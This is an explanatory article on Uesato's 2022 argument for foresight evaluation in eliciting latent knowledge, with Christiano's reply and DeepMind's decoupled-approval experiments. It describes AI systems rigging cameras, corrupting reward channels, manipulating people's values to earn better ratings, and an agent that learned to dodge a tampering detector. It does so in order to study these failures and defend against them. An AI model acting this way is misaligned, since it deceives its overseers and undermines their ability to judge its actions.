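# Jonathan Uesato on foresight and hindsight evaluation in eliciting latent knowledge

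## The ELK problem and the manipulation it leaves out (2017 to 2021)

In a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, Jonathan Uesato argued that people could teach an AI to report honestly what it knows and still end up training it to manipulate them. To avoid this, he argued, they would have to judge its actions in foresight, before the consequences could influence their judgment. Uesato said the post drew out points from the appendices of a report published in December 2021, and his argument is hard to follow without that report.

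In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a problem they considered central to aligning powerful AI. A model can hold information about a situation that its sensors do not show and that people cannot check. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the model to report that information. The work came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that looks for training methods that work even in the worst case.

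### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators. The core of the system is an outcome predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show next. A person rates these predicted futures, or trajectories, and a second model learns to imitate the ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and executes the one with the best-rated predicted video.

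The search can find defenses far too intricate for the owner to follow. The owner only has to recognize a diamond that is still on its pedestal. But some intricate sequences of actions swap the diamond for a fake, or rig the camera to keep showing a diamond after a thief has left with the real one. The predicted video looks perfect and the owner rates it highly, so the search may well select those actions. This is sensor tampering, which means making cameras or other instruments show something other than what is really happening.

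Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on adding more cameras to watch one another. That might help for a while, but a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat those cameras too, and they thought it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. They looked instead at the predictor. To predict correctly that a rigged camera will show an undisturbed diamond, the predictor has to represent the rigging somewhere in its computation. If the person rating the video could ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get a true answer, the rater could reject the plan without knowing how the theft worked.

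The obvious way to get such answers is to attach a reporter, an extra output that draws on the predictor's internal computation, and train it on cases so easy that people are sure of the answers. Two different reporters do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal representation of the world into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. The two agree on easy cases because the person is right. They give different answers when the person would be fooled, which is the situation the reporter is meant to handle. If the training labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits the data better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues then tried richer training data and penalties on complicated or slow reporters, and found a counterexample to each.

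ELK is still unsolved in this worst-case form, though methods for reading a model's internal states do reasonably well on questions whose answers researchers can check. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tried to identify which of several candidate answers a model recognized as correct, and achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 across eight models, where chance is 0.25. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now looks for mechanistic explanations of what networks do, hoping to tell whether a diamond appears on camera "for the normal reason" (*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*). In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the group's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

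### What narrow ELK covers

Christiano and colleagues aimed to solve narrow ELK, which covers only questions that already make sense to a human and have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was going on, such as whether the figure on camera is a real person. Even a perfect solution would not answer how good a given future would be, or any question that depends on concepts humans have yet to form.

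Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the question of what they ultimately want to their future selves. They sketched a way to do this through a chain of delegates, or trusted later judges. Borderline cases are also less of a concern, because by the time it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. An answer posted under the question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* describes a practical version, in which people train an AI on how much they like the actions it proposes and use ELK to get the facts they need to judge those actions.

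Narrow ELK is mostly concerned with causal history. If a screen shows happy people, the ordinary explanation is that they are safe and a working camera recorded them going about their lives. But the footage might never have come from the camera, the people might be automata or trained actors, or tiny computers might be running some of their neurons. Narrow ELK should distinguish the ordinary explanation from these alternatives, even if the reporter cannot describe what happened instead.

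An example shows the limit of this. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says Paris. If a machine in Bob's hollowed-out brain had computed the answer, it would be plainly false to say that he gave it because he learned it in school, and a good reporter must not say so. In a second case, Alice asks for a random number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in Bob's brain push him toward 7. Alice never had any explanation for the 7 except chance, so Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation.

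That concession leaves room for subtle manipulation, which means changing what people value or conclude in ways they would not endorse and cannot notice. Someone might cleverly talk a person into a position that the person would not really endorse. A virus might shift a person's long-term values while causing almost no observable short-term symptoms. Christiano and colleagues also imagine an advertisement that leads a viewer, years later, to devote their time to making paperclips. In all these cases the people on camera are real and healthy, and may be sincerely pleased with how things have gone, and a truthful reporter will confirm this. Narrow ELK cannot distinguish environmental noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand.

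Sensor tampering falsifies the evidence the judge sees, while subtle manipulation can leave the evidence accurate but change how the judge assesses it. Manipulation may also be the easier way to get a high rating. If an AI's score depends on how happy future people are with the result, winning them over could be much easier than serving them well, which might require the AI to make money in a competitive economy.

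The most direct remedy would be a more ambitious form of ELK that could identify influences on a decision that the person would disapprove of. Christiano and colleagues doubted that their approaches could do this. They proposed instead to remove the incentive for manipulation, without asking the AI about it, by separating the human who evaluates a possible world from the humans who live in it. Making the inhabitants easy to please would then not raise the world's score. They thought the basic idea could probably work but saw serious complications, especially that the evaluator may want different things from anyone in that world.

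### Decoupled feedback

That separation appeared earlier in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. RL researchers call it decoupled feedback, meaning feedback on an action or outcome that comes from a situation the action or outcome has not affected.

The idea took formal shape when Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn if the reward it observes may differ from the reward its designers intended. In their model each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, and the agent observes

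$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)),$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

If corruption can take any form, no agent can do well in general. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. In the mirror world, the corruption function reverses this flip before the agent sees the reward. The agent therefore observes the same things and behaves the same way in both worlds, so its true rewards over $t$ steps in the two worlds add up to $t$. This means any agent's worst-case regret, its shortfall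 from the best possible policy, is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Some limit on corruption is therefore necessary, but in ordinary RL a limit does not help much. Everitt and colleagues attribute this to what they call self-observing states, where the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a state inflates its own reward, no observation from another state can reveal the error. Even an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, and tries to correct for corruption, can do almost as badly as possible.

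In decoupled RL, an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, so the agent can rule out only that the true rewards are 1 and 0, respectively. A decoupled agent gets readings for both states from each state. If both sets of readings are 0 and 1, they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the assumption excludes. More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt and the agent can travel between any two states, it can learn every true reward provided that it can observe each state either from a state guaranteed to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward.

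The guarantee assumes that corruption depends on where the observer is and not on what it observes. This assumption suits a faulty sensor, but Everitt and colleagues thought that errors in human judgment probably need a different analysis. Still, a person who rates the world after an AI has spent years changing both the world and the person is in much the same position as the robot in the shower, because both evaluate a state from inside it.

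### The 2020 experiment

Uesato had worked on the practical side of this at DeepMind two years before the post. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a case close to manipulation, in which a personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy.

Their agents learn from approval, a score that a supervisor gives an action after considering its long-term consequences. The agent therefore only has to pick the action with the highest expected approval at each step. The new step is to draw two actions independently from the agent's policy, which gives each action a probability. The agent executes one, $a$, and receives feedback on the other, the query $k$. Training then adjusts only the probability of $k$.

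Suppose that executing $a$ leads to a state $s'$ that adds an amount $c_{s'}$ to whatever score comes back. In ordinary approval learning the agent receives $\delta(s,a) + c_{s'}$, where $\delta$ is the supervisor's true approval, and credits the whole sum to $a$. Actions that inflate the score therefore become more likely. With decoupling the agent receives $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$ and credits it to $k$, and the inflation has nothing to do with $k$. In the version that uses policy gradients, a standard method that adjusts action probabilities directly, the inflation contributes

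$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

to the expected update. The second factor is always zero, because probabilities must sum to one. On average the agent learns exactly what it would have learned without any tampering.

Uesato and colleagues explain the method by comparing it with a simpler one that they considered impractical. In the simpler method, which is foresight evaluation under another name, the agent describes a proposed action to a supervisor and acts only after the supervisor has scored it. Even a tampering action can't affect its own score, because it has not happened yet. Hindsight evaluation lacks this protection because people judge an action after living through its consequences.

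They tested the algorithm in REALab, a simulated 3D environment in which the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes the feedback it observes. In the main task, Unlock Door, an avatar collects small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10, and collecting it ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

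For comparison, they trained standard RL agents on reward, with and without a penalty from a neural network that detects tampering. They also trained approval agents that asked for approval of the same action they executed. One version of these used policy gradients, and the other used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. An ideal agent learned from true rewards that it could not alter.

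| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ideal agent with true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The biggest drop in tampering came from having agents maximize approval one step at a time, before decoupling was added. These agents had no reason to seek out the blocks, though they did exploit a block they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling then removed more than half of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to the ideal agent's 6%, which is presumably accidental contact. These figures are averages over two training runs per agent, which differed by less than three percentage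 points except for standard RL.

The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent it was not trained on. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to shift each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

How much of this carries over to human judges depends partly on the proof's assumption that tampering raises the score of every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues thought this assumption too strong for many real settings. Persuasion may violate it, since a person whom an AI has persuaded to favor one project may rate only that project higher. They suspected that the method could still work if the agent rarely chose actions that violate the assumption, but left the proof to future work.

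The other assumption is that the supervisor's approval is accurate. In the experiment, the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so no human had to predict what an untried action would do. Real supervisors would have to do that, and decoupling can make their job harder because they must score actions whose results they never see.

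## Uesato's argument for foresight evaluation (2022)

Uesato published his post on 6 January 2022, about three weeks after Christiano and colleagues released their report. They had thanked him in the report for his comments, and he thanked Christiano for feedback on the post. He drew on the report's appendices about narrow elicitation, subtle manipulation and defining a utility function, and wanted to state their points explicitly so that people could discuss them with more focus.

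Uesato argues that the report's approach to training protects against subtle manipulation because a human judges each action before the AI takes it. If developers changed only that, training would reward manipulation even with a perfectly honest reporter.

### What the human judges, and when

The post reduces the design to a few lines of pseudocode. The outcome predictor $f$ takes the current state of the world $s$ and a sequence of actions $a$, and returns the trajectory it expects:

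$$t = f(s, a).$$

A human gives that trajectory a score $H(t)$. The AI's policy picks the actions with the highest score:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a H(f(s,a)).$$

Taken literally, this requires searching every possible sequence of actions. A practical system would use a search that needs less compute, or train a neural network to propose high-scoring actions directly. Uesato regards these variants as essentially the same for subtle manipulation, since they all push the AI toward whatever $H$ scores highest.

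ELK enters through $H$. An honest reporter gives the human better facts, but the score is still a human judgment about those facts.

The scheme combines hindsight and foresight. The predictor learns in hindsight, as the AI tries actions, observes the outcomes, and training adjusts $f$ until its predictions match them. The human uses foresight to score the predicted results of proposed actions before they are taken. Uesato describes the report's baseline as very hindsight-based overall, partly for teaching purposes and partly because ARC wanted a method that would work for arbitrarily capable AI. He argues that much of the baseline's safety comes from the foresight part.

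In the pure hindsight version, the real world replaces $f$. The AI executes $a$, and people then score what happened. The AI can no longer look up an action's score before choosing it, so it must learn from the scores of past actions, for instance by training a network to make well-rated actions more likely. Training favors actions whose real results look good afterwards to the people who lived through them.

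The argument also applies if an AI only predicts how people will rate an outcome in hindsight and maximizes that prediction, because the predicted ratings still come from people whom the action has affected.

### The paperclip advertisement

Uesato illustrates the failure with an example from the ELK report, in which a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, the viewer starts making paperclips. Christiano and colleagues stress that the viewer can look back over the thinking that led to this decision and notice nothing wrong with it.

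Suppose an AI has to choose between this advertisement and an ordinary one, and people rate the resulting futures from 0 to 10. These ratings are invented:

| Advertisement shown | Rating by today's judge | Rating by people living in that future |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 7 |
| Paperclip | 2 | 9 |

Under foresight evaluation, the AI predicts both futures and today's judge scores them. The ordinary advertisement scores 7 and the paperclip advertisement scores 2, so training rewards showing the ordinary one. The judge only needs to see that the viewer ends up making paperclips all day, and to dislike that outcome. The judge does not need to know how the paperclip advertisement works, or even that it caused the change.

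Under hindsight evaluation, the AI shows an advertisement and people judge it five years later. The paperclip advertisement wins 9 to 7, so training rewards the AI for showing that one instead.

A perfect solution to narrow ELK does not change the hindsight result. In both futures the viewer is healthy and the recording is genuine, so a truthful reporter gives the same reassuring answers about both. The rating stays at 9 because it never depended on a false belief about the facts.

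The same reporter is valuable under foresight evaluation. Without it, the AI could show the paperclip advertisement and rig the cameras to show an ordinary life, and today's judge would give the footage a 7. Foresight evaluation and narrow ELK therefore need each other, because narrow ELK guards against faked evidence and foresight evaluation keeps the judge independent of the AI.

Hindsight ratings can be useful in some cases. Christiano and colleagues point out that subtle manipulation is rare by default, because it occurs only when someone selects actions very carefully. If an AI showed advertisements at random, it would almost never pick the one that creates a paperclip enthusiast, and the ratings five years later would probably be a fair guide to which advertisements had served people well. But an AI that maximizes those ratings selects its actions carefully, so it helps people only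 if helping them scores higher than the best available manipulation. If a third advertisement led to a future that everyone, including today's judge, rated 8, hindsight evaluation would still favor the paperclip advertisement.

Christiano and colleagues had used the advertisement to pose a harder problem. Their judge plans to trust a future self rather than look ahead to the paperclips and reject them. Not knowing how advertisements affect values, the judge does not mind which one that future self has watched. Their tentative answer is to compare many possible versions of the person who have each seen a different advertisement. Almost all of them think the paperclip outcome is bad, so the AI should not rely on the one who disagrees.

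They thought this could also fail if people slowly go crazy in any atmosphere except the normal one. Sanity would then be the unusual result across many possible atmospheres, and a rule that favors the typical verdict would discard it. They would therefore let arguments about which conditions most resemble humanity's historical environment override the typical verdict. They thought it would take much more work to find out whether the approach is viable.

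### Hindsight creep

The paperclip future is an easy case for foresight evaluation because anyone can see in advance that something has gone wrong. Uesato expects realistic futures with powerful AI to be much harder to judge. They may contain strange technologies, new ideologies and social norms, differently structured societies, and people whose preferences make little sense today. A judge may be unable to tell whether people in such a future are happy because things have gone well or because something has manipulated them.

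A procedure can look like foresight evaluation but in effect rely on the verdict of people inside the predicted future, which Uesato calls hindsight creep. This can happen simply because the judge defers to those people. Suppose the advertisement leads people to devote themselves to a practice that today's judge finds incomprehensible. If the judge fully understood the practice, they would still give that future a 2. Without that understanding, the judge goes by how happy everyone seems and gives it a 9, compared with a 7 for the ordinary future. The judge scores these futures before the AI acts, as in foresight evaluation, but the scores and the winning advertisement are the same as in hindsight evaluation.

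Judges have reasonable grounds to defer. Christiano and colleagues note that deciding whether an alien form of life has moral value might require concepts that humans do not yet have. A judge who marked down everything unfamiliar would reject good futures along with manipulated ones. But Uesato acknowledges that the ELK report had already warned against ranking outcomes by how pleased future people are with them.

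Deference does not have to be complete to change the result. Suppose the judge gives weight $w$ to the rating by people in the future and $1-w$ to their own. The ordinary future scores 7 whatever the weight. The manipulated future scores

$$2(1-w) + 9w = 2 + 7w,$$

which exceeds 7 once $w$ is above about 0.71. If the judge is also confused enough to replace the 2 with a noncommittal 5, the threshold falls to 0.5.

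Hindsight creep can also come from the reward function input, which is the information the judge receives about a trajectory. This input can be low-level, such as camera images, or high-level, such as reports that people have written. In the extreme case, developers train the predictor to output only the evaluation that someone living in the future would write. Today's judge then sees only a 9 for the paperclip future and a 7 for the ordinary one, although it would have given the paperclip future a 2 if it had seen the paperclips. Camera images have the same problem if they show people writing evaluations and the judge merely reads those evaluations.

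Narrow ELK solves only part of this problem. Christiano and colleagues consider a person who visits the SmartVault and writes a report on it. They worry most that the AI might incapacitate this person and write the report itself. An honest reporter would expose that forgery, but not a glowing report that the visitor wrote sincerely after an AI had changed what the visitor cares about.

Uesato also makes this argument in terms of decoupled feedback. Decoupling stops an AI from gaining by corrupting how the judge scores a trajectory, but it does not stop the AI from corrupting the information the judge receives. If people inside the trajectory do most of the evaluating and the judge only reads their reports, decoupling does not protect most of what an AI might corrupt.

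This also helped him understand why sensor tampering and subtle manipulation should need different solutions, which had confused him when he first read the ELK report. In his account, decoupling protects the scoring. Developers then choose inputs so low-level that an AI could only alter them blatantly, such as by interfering with the cameras, and narrow ELK can detect that kind of interference.

### Foresight and decoupling

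In the post, Uesato uses "foresight" interchangeably with "decoupled", and "hindsight" with "non-decoupled". He prefers "foresight" because the ELK report uses it. He treats the terms as equivalent because consequences cannot affect a judgment made before they happen, so foresight evaluation is decoupled by default. The simplest kinds of hindsight evaluation are not decoupled. More elaborate kinds can be, but to his knowledge they face challenges similar to those of foresight evaluation.

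The definitions in his appendix are more precise than this usage. Asking "How good would future F be?" gives decoupled feedback, but asking someone who lives in F how good the world is does not. A person can also give decoupled feedback on an action after the AI has acted, as long as the AI took a different action. The 2020 algorithm relied on this by executing one action and getting the supervisor's feedback on another.

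Hindsight creep is the reverse situation, since the judge gives the score in advance but bases it on the verdict of people the action would affect. An AI's output can also sway the judge before anything has happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later proposed this as the cause of misalignment they had observed in models trained on human feedback. Uesato's argument requires a judge whom the AI's choices have not influenced. Asking for the judgment early is the simplest way to get such a judge, but it doesn't guarantee one.

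### Uesato's remedies

A judge who understands nothing about a future must defer to the people in it. Uesato therefore wants stronger foresight evaluation, and suggests achieving it through amplification and debate. In amplification, AI systems help a person answer a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a person decides which has the better case.

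In comments on other posts, Uesato gave examples of what amplification could do. AI systems could summarize the important arguments on both sides of a difficult question, produce scientific insights that people can evaluate directly, and guide people through nested sub-questions. People check that an answer is accurate assuming its sub-answers are, then check each sub-answer the same way. A judge baffled by the strange practice in the earlier example could ask what people gave up for it, when they took it up, and whether people who saw other advertisements also came to value it. Given good answers, the judge might lower the rating back to 2 without asking the people in that future whether they are happy.

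In the comments, Uesato was also optimistic about "scalable oversight", the idea that with AI assistance people can supervise nearly all the decisions that matter. He was much more skeptical that a model could learn honesty on questions people can check and then stay honest on questions they cannot, so he preferred to strengthen the judge. When someone proposed experiments to test whether honesty would carry over in this way, he put the chance of a negative result above 80%, which he called a really rough number.

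AI assistance gives the AI another way to influence the judge. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could make a person uncertain about anything, and an uncertain judge is likely to defer. They hope that amplification or debate can prevent this by keeping the assistants aligned at every stage of training.

As a different remedy, the ELK report proposes separating the evaluator from the people in the world being evaluated. Future people would judge only futures other than their own, so someone in the ordinary future would rate the paperclip future.

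Uesato thinks this doesn't solve the main difficulty, because the future evaluators may have to assess worlds very different from their own. The method also has to be competitive, meaning that AI systems trained with it perform about as well as systems trained without such safeguards. He expects that making it competitive would require much the same techniques as ordinary foresight evaluation, and notes that developers could also use amplification or debate to answer the question directly.

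His last suggestion is that developers use the predictor only for well-scoped observables, while people with AI assistance work out for themselves which action is best. For the advertisements, the predictor might estimate how many people will watch each one and what they will buy in the following month. It would not show the next five years of the viewers' lives, so the judge would have no happy future people to defer to.

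The drawback of this restriction is that the AI can no longer adopt a plan that nobody understands just because the predicted result looks good. Christiano and colleagues feared that choosing such plans might be very effective, in which case someone might build AI that does so despite the risks. Uesato agreed that the restricted approach would not scale indefinitely, but he saw a good chance that it would stay competitive for a very long time, past the onset of transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. He stated this as his own view and did not argue for it in the post. The approach depends even more on foresight evaluation than the others, because people would have to judge proposed actions without a full prediction of where they lead.

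## The reply in the comments (2022)

The one substantial comment on Uesato's post came from an ELK report co-author, apparently Paul Christiano. Christiano agreed with most of the post but expected the foresight evaluations to be much easier than Uesato did. Uesato's forum comments up to April 2025 include no reply.

Christiano was defending a proposal in the report's appendices, under which nobody alive today has to judge the distant future at all.

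### The chain of delegates

Christiano and colleagues would use narrow ELK to choose among an AI's possible actions by asking a person only about the next 24 hours. The person looks at possible versions of themselves tomorrow and picks one to trust as a delegate. They cannot just ask the AI how good the consequences of each action would be, because narrow ELK does not cover that question. This delegation is a form of indirect normativity, which means defining an AI's goal through a procedure for working out what is good, without describing a good world directly.

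For example, the AI may be deciding whether to lock the door tonight. It predicts that tomorrow's version of the person will have eaten if it locks the door and will have missed a meal if it doesn't. The person can use ELK to check that these predictions are what they seem, and would probably choose the version who has eaten, without trying to work out the long-run effects of trusting either version.

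Call today's person $H_0$. From all the futures the AI is considering, $H_0$ picks a favorite delegate, $H_1$. The AI predicts whom $H_1$ would pick, then whom that person would pick, and so on:

$$H_0 \to H_1 \to H_2 \to \dots \to H_{\text{limit}}.$$

It then chooses today's action by predicting how much $H_{\text{limit}}$ would like it. People would normally delegate to a near-future version of themselves, but they could pick someone they consider wiser, or even a machine. If each delegate is a little wiser than the last, the later ones can judge matters that $H_0$ could not.

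The AI does not have to predict these distant opinions in any detail. It has to keep people safe, gain influence it can use flexibly, and wait for people to work out what they want. It can tell that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, even if it knows nothing else about their values.

In the comments under ARC's announcement of the report, Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI alignment, asked how this improved on a version Christiano published in 2012. Christiano answered that the older version defined the goal as the output of an extremely long computation, which an AI might be unable to reason about. The new one needs predictions only about people living in the real world under the AI's protection.

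Dai also asked how anyone could get the last delegate's opinion on today's decision, since that person would be busy with their own life. Christiano said ideally each person would be asked only what they want their own future to look like. That fails if the AI has already made an irreversible mistake. For example, it might have gained too little influence to protect people later, and nobody would notice until they asked it for something it could not deliver. Some later person then has to judge what the AI should have done earlier in a world other than their own.

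### Comparing futures that look equally good

A person looking 24 hours ahead can tell whether they have eaten or been shot, but not necessarily whether someone has manipulated them. The paperclip advertisement takes five years to work, and the viewer may look normal every day until then. Each delegate could therefore approve the next until the chain reaches one who loves paperclips.

Christiano and colleagues meant to catch this with their rule of comparing many versions of the person, drawn from futures that look equally good today. Suppose 100 versions have each seen a different advertisement. With the invented ratings from before, the one who saw the paperclip advertisement gives the paperclip future a 9, and the other 99 give it a 2. The average is 2.07, far below the 7 for the ordinary future.

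To protect people from outside attackers, the AI would also have to consider what those attackers might have done differently. Christiano and colleagues thought this could well remain an open problem even after narrow ELK was solved. An AI that plans by comparing its own possible actions has already predicted the result of each, but it may not have made such predictions for the options another agent rejected.

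Replying to Dai under ARC's announcement, Christiano described a case where the rule fails. Two AIs both try to manipulate a person in the same direction, and whenever one fails, the other succeeds. If the comparison varies the decisions of only one AI, all 100 versions of the person now give the paperclip future a 9, so averaging their ratings does not correct for the manipulation. Christiano hoped to vary the decisions of all the AIs together, but did not know whether this was realistic.

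Dai then asked why the rule would not also filter out good arguments, such as those a friend might make for changing one's values. Christiano accepted that it would, because it removes anything in the environment that significantly changes a person's values, unless the person specifically wants that influence. The ELK report does not help someone who cannot tell whether a friend is helping or manipulating them. Such a person could reflect alone until they are wise enough to decide, talk only to people they trust, or commit early to avoiding powerful AI advisers.

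### Where Christiano agreed and disagreed

In his comment on Uesato's post, Christiano agreed that ELK would not directly prevent an AI from manipulating people, and said the appendices basically proposed decoupling as the solution. He also agreed with Uesato's warning about hindsight creep, that merely deferring to future people about how good things are would bring the problem back.

He accepted that realistic futures are far too complicated for people in 2022 to judge, and that the paperclip example is very unrealistic in this respect. He said people at ARC called the bad outcomes "flourishing-prime" to stress how hard they are to tell apart from real flourishing.

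They also nearly agreed on whether it helps to have future people judge futures other than their own. Uesato had objected that those evaluators might be as baffled as a judge today. Christiano agreed that the two tasks are very similar, but said the future evaluators would be smarter. They may know the alternative futures no better than people today do, but they should have learned a great deal by then, including, he hoped, everything an AI from 2022 knows.

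Christiano thought their biggest disagreement was about how hard the required foresight evaluations are. Uesato wanted to strengthen the judge with amplification and debate because the judge would face bewildering futures. Christiano doubted that the evaluations would be very hard, or that they would overlap much with the hard parts of amplification and debate. Ideally, he thought, they would resemble how people already decide what they want to do tomorrow and trust tomorrow's self to decide about the day after. People's reasoning would not have to improve as fast as their AI, because they could take their time becoming wiser while the AI defended them.

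Uesato and Christiano were largely discussing different questions. Uesato's judge has to decide whether a strange and distant world is good, while Christiano's has to decide only whether the next short stretch of life is going well. Christiano's question is plainly easier, but it is harder to tell whether a long series of answers to it can replace an answer to Uesato's.

### Approved influences

Even the short-term question would be hard if the judge had to detect manipulation. Christiano instead imagined something like a whitelist, with people deciding in advance what they want to influence them. If advertisements designed by a powerful AI are not on the list, nobody has to work out how a particular one would affect its viewers.

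Uesato proposed giving the judge only low-level inputs, such as camera images. Christiano mostly agreed, but he counted people living normal lives, eating normal food and breathing normal air among these inputs. The aim is then to protect the conditions in which people think as well as the images that reach the judge.

An example from the report suggests how narrow ELK could check such conditions. An AI puts a strawberry on a plate. If the AI assembled the object from scratch, there may be no clear answer to whether it is a strawberry, and Christiano and colleagues do not expect ELK to supply one. But a person can ask whether the strawberry came from a plant, whether that plant grew from another strawberry's seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Narrow ELK covers these questions because they are about ordinary causal history. Christiano and colleagues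 hope to establish in a similar way that human reflection is working correctly.

Food is an easy case, though. Christiano acknowledged a difficulty that Dai had often raised. People's views develop largely through contact with other people, who also compete with one another. Leaving conversation off the list would cut people off from much of what makes them wiser, but including it would let in arguments that someone's AI adviser has optimized to persuade. Narrow ELK might reveal that an AI wrote the argument, but it could not reveal whether the argument was manipulative.

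### Judging 2030 from 2029

Christiano did not expect these checks to guide people for more than a very short time. Someone in 2022 who watches a person in 2030 may be unable to tell whether things are going well, and should not simply ask that person. Instead, the observer in 2022 defers to someone in 2029 about whether 2030 looks good, having already established that 2029 is going well by deferring to someone in 2028. Christiano called this a bit scary, but on reflection not really worse than the present situation, in which people use their own judgment to plan the next year.

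This differs from hindsight evaluation because no one judges their own situation. The person in 2029 judges 2030 before its events can affect them, and someone in 2028 has already judged the person in 2029. But this protects the judge only from influences that begin in 2030. If the viewer saw the paperclip advertisement in 2025, it may already be influencing the person who judges 2030 from 2029. The chain therefore depends on the list of approved influences, or on the comparison between equally good futures, to stop slow-acting manipulation at the start.

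Small errors also accumulate. If each step has an independent probability $p$ of sending the chain permanently astray, the share of chains still on course after $n$ steps is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each step carried a 1% risk of going off course, about 60% of chains would still be on course after 50 steps, or half a century if each step is a year. With daily steps, as in the report's sketch, fewer than 3% would be on course after one year. Keeping 60% on course for 50 years of daily steps would require a risk per step of about 1 in 36,000.

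The formula gives too pessimistic an estimate if people can notice their mistakes. Suppose a chain that has gone astray has a 4% chance of recovering at each step. About 82% of chains would then be on course after 50 steps, and the share would never fall below 80%. People can often recover from ordinary bad decisions in this way, but they are much less likely to recover from subtle manipulation, since they see nothing to correct.

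Christiano and colleagues had expected the worry about small errors and considered the risk reasonable and essentially inevitable. They argued that people without AI also make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and that their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions rests on the same "bucket brigade". With AI, people can still be as cautious about how they grow and learn as they would have been before. Christiano and colleagues said the question of whether this process leads somewhere good seems basically the same without AI, and they did not claim that it does.

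That is a good answer for accidental errors but a weaker one for errors that a search finds. In the report's procedure, each person picks a favorite delegate from every future the AI is considering. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 looks slightly better than the rest because something has subtly changed them. Someone who considers a handful of possible tomorrows will almost never meet such a candidate, but a search through 5,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The comparison with life before AI therefore holds only if the safeguards against manipulation work.

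### What the easy case requires

The reply listed several assumptions behind the chain. The AI must find it relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while it pursues complex plans to gain influence. Until people have worked out what they want, they must be content for AI systems to do only what is basic by today's moral standards. Both the AI and the people must also be capable of reasoning about the situation that is at least as good as the report's.

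The first assumption matters most to the dispute with Uesato because it keeps the coming year ordinary enough to judge. If people can live much as they do now while their AI competes on their behalf, someone in 2029 can judge 2030 about as well as people now judge the year ahead. But if they can keep up with rivals only by quickly adopting technologies and advisers they do not understand, even the next year may be as bewildering as the futures Uesato described. Christiano and colleagues recognized this danger and made it their main priority to keep people who take the cautious path competitive.

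The AI's own plans are another problem. People can judge whether they are fed and safe without knowing whether their AI is gaining the influence it will need in 20 years. Christiano had discussed this case with Dai, where nobody notices the failure until it is too late to fix. Later people must then evaluate complicated futures other than their own, so Uesato's argument for stronger evaluators applies to them. Christiano could answer that they will know far more than people do today, but they would also be judging a more complicated world.

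Christiano thought that even without any worries about alignment, it would be hard for people to become the kind of people they would want to defer to, and he was not very confident that they would do it well. He added that foresight evaluation might be closely related to using AI to increase wisdom ahead of other abilities. This is fairly close to Uesato's wish for AI-assisted judgment, though Christiano regarded it as a somewhat separate problem from alignment.

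## Experiments on foresight and hindsight feedback (2022 to 2026)

Since 2022, several groups have compared feedback that depends on an action's consequences with feedback that does not. Their experiments are relevant to the choice between hindsight and foresight, but they do not test the claims in Uesato's post, because none of them trained an honest reporter or gave an AI the chance to change what its judge valued.

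### Reasoning steps and final answers

Ten months after the post, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a language model on grade-school math. Outcome-based feedback checks only the final answer, while process-based feedback covers each step of the reasoning. In the simplest form of process-based feedback, the model imitates solutions that people wrote.

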